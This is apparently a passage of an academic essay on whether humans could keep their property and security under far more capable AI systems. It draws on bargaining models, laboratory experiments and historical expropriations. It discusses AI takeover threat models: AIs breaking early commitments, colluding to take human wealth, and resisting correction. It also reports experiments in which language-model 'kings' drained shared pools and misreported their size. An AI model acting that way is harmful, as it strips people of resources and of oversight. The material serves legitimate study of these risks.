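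How well they would do still depends on bargaining power. With $\gamma=0.0001$ and humans losing half their old payoff in a breakdown, the model gives the following results.

| AI bargaining power $p$ | Human holdings compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 times |
| 0.9 | 2.8 times |
| 0.99 | 1.07 times |
| 0.999 | 0.47 times |

Even with equal bargaining power, humans end up with about five times their old holdings rather than a hundred times. Beyond five times, more wealth barely raises their payoff, so they give up the rest for little in return. They also stand to lose everything they own if talks fail. If reliable courts let them keep their hundredfold holdings in that case, those holdings would be their disagreement point, and they could not end up with less, however weak their bargaining power. In this model, secure title, where it exists, is worth more to humans than any plausible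 increase in their share.

### How much an AI would have to care

Suppose now that humans contribute nothing and can't do any damage. Only care is left. Giving humans $x_h$ costs the AI $\kappa x_h$ of its goal and brings humans a payoff of $b_H$. An AI will do this only if $\alpha b_H$ is greater than $(1-\alpha)\kappa x_h$. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the alignment $\alpha^*$ that humans need:

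$$\alpha^*\ge\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+b_H}.$$

The bound holds for any level of bargaining power and any method of dividing the gains. Mohseni also gives an exact value for this payoff formula, $\kappa/(\kappa+s/e)$, in the limit where the AI has all the bargaining power. For $s=1{,}000{,}000$, two levels of capability give very different results.

| AI capability $\kappa$ | Lower bound on alignment | Exact requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
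|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.9994 | 0.9996 |

Mohseni warns that these numbers depend on the units in which the two payoffs are expressed, so 0.61 has no meaning by itself. In any units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI's use for resources keeps outgrowing human productivity, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. If the two grow at the same pace, the requirement does not change. Rich humans are safer from an AI that has become a million times more capable than from one that has become a billion times more capable, even though they own the same amount in both cases.

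Clearing the bar would not guarantee humans 0.01% of everything, either. An AI with $\alpha=0.99$, a capability of a million and all the bargaining power would leave humans with about 4.6 times their old holdings. They would have over 95% less property than in the running example, but their payoff would be only about 1% lower. This AI cares a great deal about human welfare but not about how much humans own. With a capability of a billion, the same AI would leave them no more than their disagreement point.

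AIs that care about humans also have to survive competition with AIs that don't. Mohseni supposes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves humans nothing then outcompetes one that leaves them a share, unless it can expect to lose at least that share in penalties. A smaller human share is therefore easier to sustain. If aligned variants give up only 0.01% of their resources, a 1% chance of losing 2% is enough to stop a selfish variant from spreading. If they give up 10%, the expected penalty has to be at least 10%.

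Without penalties, even a few selfish AIs would outgrow the generous ones, which would grow more slowly because they used resources to support humans, and eventually could no longer do so. Mohseni proves that the human share would eventually fall to $x_h$ or below if any AI with resources cared too little about humans. In the running example, humans would lose at least 99% of what they owned without any AI seizing it. Penalties are fragile if AIs do the monitoring, because each selfish variant that replaces an aligned one leaves fewer honest monitors.

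### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

This analysis compares agreements at a single moment. But humans would start out owning everything and would presumably negotiate before they became weak. A good early bargain might therefore solve the problem, but only if the AI would keep it.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes a bargaining model that political scientists use to explain war and applies it to AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with those of humans. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of everything, fighting is worth $0.5\times0.8=40\%$ of the total to each. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the general point that rivals would do better to divide what they want roughly in proportion to their military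 strength than to fight.

Wars nevertheless happen, and James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational parties have two main reasons to fight. They may disagree about who would win, especially when each has reason to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Robert Powell later showed that commitment problems can cause war even between parties that know everything relevant about each other.

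A small example shows why. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources in each of ten periods. A war in the first period would be an even contest, would destroy 20% of resources permanently, and would give the winner everything afterwards. Fighting at once is worth $0.5\times0.8\times10=4$ units to each side, and an equal division in every period would give each side 5. But suppose that after the first period the human chance of winning drops to 5%. The AI could then get 76% of each period's resources by fighting, so humans could hope for at most 24%. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first period, they would end up with no more than

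$$1+9\times0.24=3.16\text{ units}.$$

Humans do better by fighting at once, even though an equal split would suit both sides. The AI would promise that split, but humans can foresee that it would later gain by breaking the promise. If the contest lasted only two periods, the AI could offer humans enough in the first to prevent a fight, since fighting would be worth only 0.8 to them. Commitment problems are worst when the coming change in power is large and lasting.

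Goldstein expects AI to meet both conditions. Its abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and could grow faster if AI systems improved themselves. He cites work suggesting that sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to adjust the terms. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who let an AI improve itself.

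In Mohseni's version, humans can halt the move to more capable and independent AI instead of fighting. They halt when they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the present one, and both sides may lose something as a result. In one set of calculations, wasteful halts occurred in 65% of possible futures if the AI didn't care about humans, and in 86% if its level of care, $\alpha$, was 0.8. The figure was still 43% at 0.99, and the halts disappeared once $\alpha$ rose just above 0.995. Moderate care made wasteful halts more common because it gave humans a better initial deal, so they had more to lose by going on.

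Foreign investors face a related problem called the obsolescing bargain. An enforceable promise would solve it, so Mohseni recommends obtaining commitments early, while humans can still refuse to proceed.

Goldstein's argument applies mainly to the transition. He says that models of strategic conflict have little application when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Open war is therefore most likely while humans still own a large part of the world and can see their position weakening. By the time they own 0.01%, they may have nothing to gain by starting a war, and the danger is that those who own the rest will change the terms without fighting.

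### When share and leverage come apart

In these models, the share a party gets from the bargain depends on how useful each side is, how much damage it can do, how much bargaining power it has and what it would keep if talks failed. A fall in the human share may therefore mean that humans have lost leverage, but it may equally mean that AI has become productive while human leverage stayed the same, as in the first two rows of the Nash example.

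A small share can come with a lot of leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on, such as computing. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay better off than before AI until it is 92% independent. When it is only 50% independent, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has weaker bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If those assumptions are right, humans could be doing well on average while most are worse off than before AI.

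People could also own half of everything and still have little leverage if an AI ran their factories and weapons, didn't need the owners, and could switch off their access before they noticed. Their wealth would increase the gain from robbing them without making it harder to do.

Share still affects leverage where wealth can buy it, for example through guards, lawyers and independent power plants. But suppose the damage humans could do is a fixed multiple $c$ of what they own, so that $\gamma=cx$. An uncaring AI that doesn't need them will then prefer leaving them alone to fighting when $x<\gamma$, which means when $c>1$, whatever their share. Humans with 0.01% of resources can do a thousandth as much damage as humans with 10%, but the AI would also gain a thousandth as much by robbing them.

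Premise 1 is therefore too simple. A falling share may weaken humans relative to the whole economy without weakening them relative to what they have to defend. The falling share becomes dangerous if defence has large fixed costs, which make small holdings disproportionately hard to protect, or if the AI's weapons improve faster than human defences. Either could easily happen, but a falling share does not by itself imply that it will.

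### Whether anyone would bother

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as humans become less important to the economy, AIs can harm them more easily but gain less by doing so. For example, hunter-gatherers rarely threaten anyone's goals today, so few people have a reason to oppose them, but many would have one if hunter-gatherers ran the major governments.

In the running example, taking everything humans owned would make the digital economy about 0.01% richer. Even a small risk of disorder might outweigh that gain. But this reasoning applies less well to smaller groups within the digital majority. If a clan with 1% of the economy took everything humans owned, it would become 1% richer, and a clan with 0.01% would double its wealth. Hunter-gatherers have also often lost land to people who didn't regard them as a threat but wanted to farm it.

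Barnett considers the comparison with wild animals, many of which humans kill by clearing forests without meaning them any harm. He gives three reasons why humans might fare better: they can talk, plan and make agreements; they might enhance themselves enough to keep up; and AIs might protect weaker agents because they expect to be weaker themselves one day. Digital minds may well become obsolete, so they could have this last reason even if they have nothing to fear from old age. However, they could protect obsolete AIs and leave humans out.

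In a reply to Barnett, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Fearon's reasoning gives humans very little reassurance. AIs that didn't care about humans would all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property. Both sides would do better to negotiate a settlement than to fight, but the settlement would amount to extortion, and its terms would get worse for humans as they became less able to resist. In the end, the AIs might offer them only a painless death in return for not fighting. Barnett answers that humans would still be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more.

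That answer doesn't follow from economic growth. In the third row of the Nash example, the total is ten times larger than in the first, yet humans end up below their old level. This can happen because the disagreement point, which Mohseni distinguishes from life before AI, determines how little the weaker side can be made to accept, even when growth leaves more to share.

Mohseni does concede to Barnett that if an AI can get what it wants without touching anything humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails ($\delta=0$) and keep their old standard of living. But $\delta$ can be positive even if no AI attacks anyone. It is enough for an AI to want the same land, energy and materials as humans and be able to outbid them. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses owned nothing, though,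 and humans whose wealth had grown a hundredfold could keep buying what they needed as long as prices didn't rise faster than their wealth.

The case for optimism is therefore strongest if human needs can be met with very few resources and AI goals have limits. Suppose that the value an AI puts on resources doesn't grow with its capability, which amounts to setting $\kappa=1$. In the running example, the lower bound on alignment then falls from 0.9994 to about 0.0000016, so almost any concern for humans would be enough. Whether AI goals are like this matters far more to the result than whether humans own 0.01% of everything or 10%. Mohseni notes that technology can reduce the land, food and energy that humans need only up to a point, and expects open-ended goals to absorb whatever resources an AI can get. That expectation is reasonable for an AI that wants as much as possible of something,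 but many goals aren't open-ended, and the model doesn't show which kind an AI would have.

Limited goals wouldn't satisfy humans who also want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni considers people who put a weight $c$ on control and care about it so much that no increase in consumption would make up for losing all of it. If an AI with overwhelming bargaining power achieves a fraction $\bar{g}$ of its limited goal, and human control would correct it with probability $\rho$, they can be better off than before AI only if

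$$\alpha\ge\frac{\rho\bar{g}}{\rho\bar{g}+c}.$$

If $c=0.3$ and the AI fully achieves its goal, it needs an alignment of at least 0.25 to accept correction that would succeed 10% of the time. It needs at least 0.75 if correction would succeed 90% of the time, because more effective oversight threatens its goal more. Neither figure depends on how rich humans are. People who want only comfort may be easy to satisfy, but people who want what Pettit calls freedom are asking the AI to accept a check on its power, and growth doesn't make that any easier to grant.

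## Experiments and field studies of weak bargainers and insecure owners

In Mohseni's model, people with no leverage get only what the stronger side cares to give them. Economists have recreated this situation on a small scale in laboratories since the 1980s, usually with students and modest sums. The results show how much people's generosity depends on the weaker side being able to refuse. They can't predict how a digital majority would treat anyone, because the subjects were human.

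### Losing the right to refuse

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject the split. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues ran both games with and without real payment in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994). With real money at stake, outcomes differed significantly between the games, even when the sum was doubled. Proposers would have offered the same in both games if fairness were their only motive.

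The most common offer in ultimatum games is often half the money. In dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse, dictators give away about 20% on average, and usually more than 60% of them give something, as List (2007) reports in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. The right to refuse is therefore valuable, even though using it costs the responder money. Proposers know that real people turn down offers they find insulting, even though a purely self-interested responder would accept a penny. This fits Hume's view that weak parties get better treatment if they can make others feel their resentment.

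Humans in the running example already own something that the digital majority could take, so a dictator who can only give is a poor model of that majority. List tested a closer game with undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Each player had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share with an anonymous partner in a different room. In some versions, the dictator could also take money from the partner. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

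| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner | Partner's average final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

When dictators could also take a dollar, the proportion who gave anything fell by half, although they could still give as much as before. List suggests that the available choices affect what people think others expect of them. A dictator who gives nothing looks selfish if he could only keep or give, but decent if he could have taken money and didn't. If this is right, the usual 20% gift is a poor predictor of how people would treat an owner they could take from.

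Earning the money made a large difference. Two thirds of the dictators in the last version neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. But since partners lost an average of a dollar each, those 13 must have taken an average of at least $3.60. Respect for earned property fully protected most partners but did little for the rest. If the 47 dictators had voted on a common rule, the owners would probably have kept everything, but a clan of digital minds that could act alone could take from human owners without winning a vote.

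It is also unclear whether digital minds would see human wealth as earned. Once human labour had lost most of its market value, people's wealth would come mainly from inheritance, endowments and early investments, which might look more like windfalls.

List's experiment measured what powerful people do, so it bears on premise 2 and on the danger of later loss, but not on whether exposure is bad in itself. List had no reason to ask whether partners whose dictators left their $5 alone were still worse off for having been briefly at a stranger's mercy.

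### Majority rule and the people left out

A digital majority that governed by voting would have to agree on what to do. Experiments on such decisions often follow a model by David Baron and John Ferejohn. A randomly chosen member of a group proposes how to divide a sum, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and someone else may get to propose a division.

Suppose three people are dividing 100 units and each rejected proposal halves the total. If a proposal fails, each person can expect a third of the remaining 50, or about 17, so an offer of 17 is enough to win a vote. Under majority rule, a self-interested proposer wins one vote, keeps 83 and leaves the third person with nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both votes and keeps only about 66.

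Real proposers don't always bargain this hard, but the prediction about outsiders holds up well. Most groups that decide by majority rule settle on the smallest coalition that can win, and the people outside it get nothing. This also happens when players can make proposals and vote whenever they like, although the proposer's advantage then disappears. When groups divide a loss instead of a gain, most plans that pass by majority put nearly all of it on a few members. Humans facing a tax designed by digital voters would be closer to this case.

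Proposers leave people out because they don't need their votes, and this requires no hostility. A veto protects people who would otherwise get nothing, but groups that decide by unanimity tend to take longer.

A weak bargaining position can be an advantage under majority rule. In one three-person bargaining experiment, players had different fallback payments if talks failed. A high fallback helped players when everyone had to agree. When a majority was enough, the player with the highest fallback was more likely to be left out of the deal, presumably because that player's vote cost more. However, this didn't consistently reduce the player's average earnings.

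So humans might find digital partners for the vote trades they would need, because humans would accept little in return. But each player in the experiment had a third of the votes, far more than humans would have, and humans would gain little from trades made on those terms.

Laboratory groups usually consist of strangers who have no lasting reason to exclude one person rather than another. The results therefore show that majorities often leave somebody with nothing, but not that they would exclude the same people every time. What Christiano calls a persistent minority arises only if winning coalitions can form around some visible and permanent difference, and the difference between humans and digital minds could be one.

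### Language models as kings and bargainers

Some recent experiments replace the students with language models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a design that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker used in 2011 with 280 people in groups of four. Each group shares a pool of $120. Players earn $1 for every $3 they take from the pool, and everyone gets a quarter of whatever is left. In one version, the fourth player is a "king" who moves last and can take everything the others left in the pool.

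In the 2011 experiment, people played only once. Borah had language models play for up to twelve rounds. The remaining money doubled after each round, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed permanently. Borah ran each version five times per model. These are the results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve rounds, equal players | Runs that lasted twelve rounds, with a king | Average fraction of the remaining pool that the king took each round |
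|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 30% |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | none | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | none | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | none | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | none | 90% |

Across all eleven models, introducing a king reduced the survival rate by 73%, or by 87% if the king could also misreport the size of the pool to the others.

The kings who emptied the pool also hurt themselves. A king who takes $3 gains $1 but loses 75 cents from the shared remainder, so he makes 25 cents and gives up all the later rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, the four players together earned about $42 when one of them was king, while each player in a group of equals earned about $258. In a separate test, the model picked a sustainable amount every time, so it could do the relevant reasoning. All six models in the table identified restraint as more profitable over several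 rounds at least 92% of the time.

Some of these kings took nearly everything, even though they gained very little and lost a lot later. This weakens the argument that digital minds wouldn't take human property because they would gain so little from it. The players in each group were also copies of one model, so having the same mind as the king gave the weaker players little protection.

Some models did show restraint, however. The groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash survived every run with an ordinary king, and Gemini's kings took only 15% of what remained. Each version was run only five times, and these models have since been superseded. The weaker players also couldn't talk to each other, punish the king or leave, as people in a real society might. The experiment is less useful for predicting how any particular future majority would behave than for showing that a system's behaviour among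 equals is a poor guide to its behaviour with power.

The right to refuse an offer protects a weak party only to the extent that the party can bargain well. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), stronger language models got higher payoffs from weaker ones in an ultimatum game with several turns. As the proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro got an average payoff of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, which could reject its offers.

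Humans could face the same problem through the agents that represent them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Each person had a $100 budget, and the models negotiated without consulting the owners. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5.

Sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People who told their agents to negotiate aggressively did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

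The participants hardly noticed that Haiku got them worse prices. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People can therefore be worse off without knowing it, which matters for humans who would depend on digital agents to trade and litigate for them. But these people missed out on a better price, while someone who is merely exposed to another's power may not have lost anything of this kind.

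### Paying to keep control

People who dislike depending on a majority's permission might care only about what the majority could do to their property, or they might want control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tried to distinguish these motives.

In an experiment by Bartling and colleagues, a "principal" wants a project to go well and can either make the decisions or hand them to an agent with different preferences. According to a 2015 outline of the working-paper version, principals who delegate can set a minimum level of effort for the agent, which limits how badly the agent can treat them. Suppose that keeping control is worth $10 to a principal, and that she delegates only if the minimum effort makes delegation worth at least $12. She then gives up as much as $2 to make the decisions herself. The experiment found that a large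 majority of subjects valued decision rights beyond their practical benefits.

Bowen objected to desire-based accounts of risk on the grounds that many people lack the relevant desires. If the experiment is a good guide, most people, though not all, want control. This supports a version of premise 3 on which exposure harms people by frustrating something they want.

Delegation, however, only partly matches domination. A principal who delegates knows that the agent will make the decision, whereas a person whom Pettit calls dominated may make every decision herself because the stronger party never steps in. A closer test would give an outsider the power to overrule participants' choices, tell participants that the outsider almost never uses it, and measure how much they would pay to remove it. If they paid more than the expected loss, and dislike of risk didn't explain the difference, that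 would show they value non-domination. Even then, the experiment would show only what people want when they know about the power, not whether getting what they want makes their lives better.

The desire for control may also be weaker in groups. In later experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed a much lower intrinsic value on decision rights than individuals did, often close to zero, while teams that argued valued them very highly. Humans would hold much of their power through states and other groups, so a united government might give up control in exchange for compensation that many of its citizens would refuse.

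### Farmers who could lose their land

Laboratory experiments cannot keep people at another's mercy for years, but many farmers have lived that way. In *The Profits of Power*, Goldstein and Udry (2008) studied Akwapim in southern Ghana, where leaders of extended families allocate most farmland according to need and political influence. They selected 60 married couples in each of four village clusters and interviewed each husband and wife 15 times over two years.

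Farmers almost never lose a plot while they are cultivating it, but they risk losing it when they leave it fallow. Maize and cassava farmers there have to leave land fallow because they don't use fertiliser on these crops. Soil scientists recommend fallowing for six to eight years, but the median farmer waited only four.

Even in the safest group, men who held local office and farmed their own family's land, the estimated risk of losing a fallow plot was 20% a year. For women who held no office and farmed other families' land, it was over 40%. The chance of still having a plot after six years was therefore about 26% for the men and less than 5% for the women.

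Farmers with a local office, such as family head or chief's spokesman, left their land fallow for almost two years longer than others in their household. They might have been better farmers, so Goldstein and Udry also compared plots belonging to the same person. Office holders left land they got from their own extended family fallow for over two years longer than their other plots, as one would expect if their political position protected that land in particular.

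Wealth didn't protect land the way local power did. An extra million cedis, which was more than the average person's wealth apart from land, was associated with a fallow period about a month shorter, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports the distinction between how much people own in absolute terms and how secure their ownership is, although the richest villagers were far less than a hundred times as rich as their neighbours.

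Because of this insecurity, farmers left their land fallow too briefly. Goldstein and Udry estimated that longer fallow periods would have raised average household farm profits by roughly a quarter to four fifths. If farmers lost as much throughout the parts of Ghana with similar customs, the losses came to nearly 1% of national income. Wives earned much less per hectare than their husbands, and shorter fallow periods accounted for the whole difference.

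Many of these farmers actually lost land, so they did not face a pure risk. But a farmer who cut her fallow short and never lost a plot still harvested less, so exposure harmed her too. That harm depended on her knowing about the danger. If she had not known, she would have left the land fallow for longer and, with luck, harvested more.

The size of the danger also matters. In Goldstein and Udry's model, a farmer values profits a year away at

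$$\frac{1-\omega}{1+\rho}$$

of what the same profits would be worth now, where $\omega$ is the yearly risk of losing the fallow plot and $\rho$ is the farmer's discount rate. With a discount rate of 10%, a one-in-three risk makes the farmer as impatient as someone with secure land and a discount rate of 65%. The 0.1% risk used earlier for a digital majority would raise the effective rate only from 10% to 10.1%. Rational planners would barely change what they did, so the losses in Ghana shouldn't be read as a forecast for humans who faced such a small risk.

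Goldstein and Udry think the power to reallocate land also provides insurance for people in need, and they note that West Africa has almost no rural landless class. This arrangement disadvantages farmers with little influence, so a village might want to keep the insurance but limit who can lose land and when.

### Squatters with new titles

In Ghana, exposure to loss and actual loss occurred together. Evidence from Peru comes closer to isolating the effects of security, because the government changed people's legal position without giving them new homes. Between 1996 and 2003 it issued property titles to more than 1.2 million urban households, many of them squatters. The programme reached regions at different times, and some households already had stronger rights than others. *Entitled to work* (Field 2007) used these differences to estimate that titles substantially increased the hours people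 worked.

Families without a title probably kept someone at home to guard the house. A family could lose that person's time every day for years, even if no one ever tried to evict them.

But a family guards its house only if it thinks someone might take it. Field's result therefore supports the claim that insecurity harms people who know they are insecure, but it doesn't show whether an untitled family that felt perfectly safe was any worse off for lacking a title. A title can also have other benefits, such as making the property easier to sell, so some effects of a titling programme may not come from feeling safer.

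### The health of insecure workers

Workers who fear losing their jobs provide the best evidence on anxiety. *No security* (2002) combined the results of earlier studies and found that job insecurity was associated with worse health and worse attitudes towards work. According to *Health effects of job insecurity*, job insecurity can harm health as much as unemployment does.

Insecurity may harm people even after it ends. *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* followed workers in Germany, where labour laws protect them comparatively well. Their mental and physical health worsened when they felt their jobs were insecure and recovered only partly afterwards. Repeated periods of insecurity did more lasting harm, and less educated people suffered more.

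*Moving on Up Now?* (2025), which combined 237 studies, linked job insecurity to people leaving, or wanting to leave, their employer or occupation. Humans under a digital majority might not have the leverage that comes from being able to leave. That could make their position worse, since *Health effects of job insecurity* reports that insecurity does less harm to workers who could easily find another job.

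It is hard to establish how much of the association is causal, because people in poor health have more reason to worry about their jobs. Rudolph, Shoss and Zacher (2025) surveyed 1,666 German employees in 33 monthly waves for *Dynamic and Reciprocal Relations Between Job Insecurity and Physical and Mental Health*, and found that deteriorating health was followed by greater concern about job loss, which then threatened their health further. *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum*, a study of first-time parents, found that mothers who felt insecure at work during pregnancy later had more symptoms of depression, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the symptoms they already had.

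Some of the harm is probably real, though, which is enough to support a limited version of premise 3. People who fear for their livelihoods can suffer badly even if they keep them. It is less clear whether rich humans would fear a digital majority in the same way. Someone with a hundred times her old wealth could lose much of it and still live well, but if the majority could take everything, she might be more frightened than a worker who would at least get unemployment benefits.

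Surveys like these usually ask people whether they feel insecure, so they miss people like Herington's Bao, who has a dangerous heart defect and doesn't know it. Researchers could try to fill the gap by finding companies that secretly considered closing a factory but decided not to, and comparing the workers there with workers whose jobs were never in question. If the first group turned out to be less healthy, the obvious explanation would be that rumours had spread or that managers had behaved differently. If the groups were equally healthy, a follower of Pettit could reply that the first group still kept their jobs only by the owners' permission, and that nobody had claimed this would affect their health.

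## The historical record and the present position

The insecure farmers in Ghana and workers in Germany depended on people only somewhat more powerful than themselves. In the running example, digital minds are thousands of times richer than humans. The closest precedents are groups that became very weak relative to a government, a neighbour or a rising class. Some soon lost their property too, while others still have it generations later.

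### Owners who lost their property

In 1535 England and Wales had 825 monasteries. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) reports that these, together with cathedrals and parish churches, owned about a third of the land. Henry VIII, who had made himself head of the Church the year before, ordered a survey of the income of every religious house. Between 1536 and 1540 Parliament gave all monastic property to the Crown. Many houses surrendered peacefully, and the monks and nuns received pensions. The king soon sold the land to pay for a war with France.

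The monasteries were vulnerable despite being among the largest landowners in the country. They couldn't resist the king once he had broken with the pope, and their wealth made them worth robbing. Between 1436 and 1688, the share of land owned by the Church and the Crown fell from 25–35% to 5–10%. The share owned by the gentry, a class of commercial farmers, rose from 25% to nearly half, while that of the great landowners stayed roughly stable.

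Many buyers of monastic land had been the monasteries' bailiffs and stewards. They had collected the rents and dealt with the outside world for the monks, so they presumably knew what the estates were worth. Humans who left digital minds to run their farms and factories would give those minds the same advantage.

Native American nations lost far more. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, by Farrell, Burow and colleagues, compares the earliest documented territory of each tribe in what is now the contiguous United States with its land today. The total area fell by 98.9% if land shared by several tribes is counted once for each tribe, and by 93.9% if it is counted only once. About 42% of the tribes have no land that the federal government or a state recognises. The rest have, on average, 2.6% of their former area.

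These figures are rough. A tribe with territory in any part of a county counts as present in all of it, which may exaggerate some losses, but the historical records also leave out some tribes and some land. No plausible correction would change the overall pattern.

The losses continued after most tribes were no longer a military threat. In 1887 they held about 138 million acres, roughly 7% of the contiguous United States. That year the Dawes Act allowed the government to divide communal land into individual plots and sell the rest to settlers. Farrell and colleagues cite the usual estimate that tribes lost 90 million acres this way. That added only about 5% to everyone else's land, but a settler who got a farm could gain a great deal. So the fact that the majority had little to gain collectively didn't protect the tribes, and it might not protect humans from a small clan of digital minds.

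Foreign companies have often lost property to governments much poorer than their own. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which the terms of an investment get worse once the investor has sunk capital into it. Suppose a mine costs \$100 million to build and then earns \$20 million a year for ten years. The government promises to take only a quarter of the earnings, leaving the company a total profit of \$50 million. But once the mine is built, the company can't move it. If the government raises its cut to 90%, the company will still prefer \$2 million a year to nothing. This is a commitment problem, and humans who spent their capital building a digital economy could face it too.

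In *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, Kennedy (1992) counted 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. An act means the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Only 28 of more than 300 governments carried out 374 of these acts. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent independence struggles, mostly in former colonies where foreigners still owned important industries.

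Kennedy thinks resentment of this dependence explains the wave of expropriations better than calculations of bargaining power do. If he is right, how humans acquired their property could matter as much as how much they owned. Digital minds that had worked unpaid for decades might see human endowments much as newly independent countries saw foreign-owned mines.

Expropriation also depended on opportunity. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that from 1960 to 2006 governments were more likely to take over oil companies when prices were high and political institutions were weak. A summary on VoxEU adds that expropriation became more likely within a country when its institutions weakened. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, repeated an earlier analysis of fifty countries and found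 that internal conflict explained less than 7% of the variation in expropriation. He suspects that economic trouble causes both. This fits the finding about oil prices, since a government short of money has more reason to seize a valuable oilfield.

Expropriation became much rarer after 1980, partly because governments had already taken most of the mines and oilfields. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline had continued and thought a revival unlikely in the near future. Cases rose again from the mid-1990s, though not to the level of the 1970s.

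### Owners who kept it

Small states are the most encouraging example. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 lost their independence, 50 of them through violence, but violent losses of independence almost stopped after 1945. Luxembourg could not have defeated its neighbours in that period and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, yet both remain independent. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out within seven months.

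Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States has had its own reasons to support. Small states therefore survive largely because strong states restrain one another. The norm didn't prevent Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014, and Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained it much more. Large states have a stake in the norm because it protects their borders too. Digital minds would have a similar stake in a general rule against theft, but not in a rule that protected only humans.

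Some aristocracies have also kept much of their wealth after losing political power. The House of Lords lost its power to veto most British laws in 1911, yet the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. But many families sold land to pay the tax on inherited estates, which reached a top rate of 80% in 1949.

The fates of German landowners were more varied, and depended less on what they owned than on which army occupied their part of the country. In 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone took all estates of more than 100 hectares without compensation, while most large landowners in the western zones kept theirs. A year earlier the two groups had lived under the same government and much the same property law.

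Votes help protect pensioners, but a government can still take their savings. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension accounts worth nearly \$30 billion. The legislature replaced property the contributors owned with a claim on the state pension, which it could later revise.

### Choosing the cases

Selected examples could make humans' prospects look either hopeless or safe. Historians study confiscations but write little about long periods in which a weak group kept its farms. On the other hand, aristocrats who still own land are easier to find today than those who lost it. Working out how often weakness leads to expropriation would require a list of all the groups whose relative power collapsed, including those that lost nothing, and no such list exists for property in general.

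In Kennedy's data, the 28 governments he singles out committed about 13 acts each, while the average for all 300 or so was about two. Anyone who treated the 28 as typical would overestimate the danger almost sevenfold. Even the overall average doesn't measure the risk to an individual owner, because it leaves out the number of firms each government could have taken but didn't.

The political scientist Michael Albertus reduces this problem in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) by using data on land reform in Latin America from 1930 to 2008 that include the years in which governments took no land. He finds that dictatorships redistributed more land than democracies. Large reforms were most likely when rulers didn't depend on landowners for support and few institutions could stop them. In Peru, for example, the officers who seized power in 1968 had weak ties to the landed elite, and military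 governments then expropriated nearly half of all private farmland. In democracies, landowners could often use legislatures and courts to block or dilute reform.

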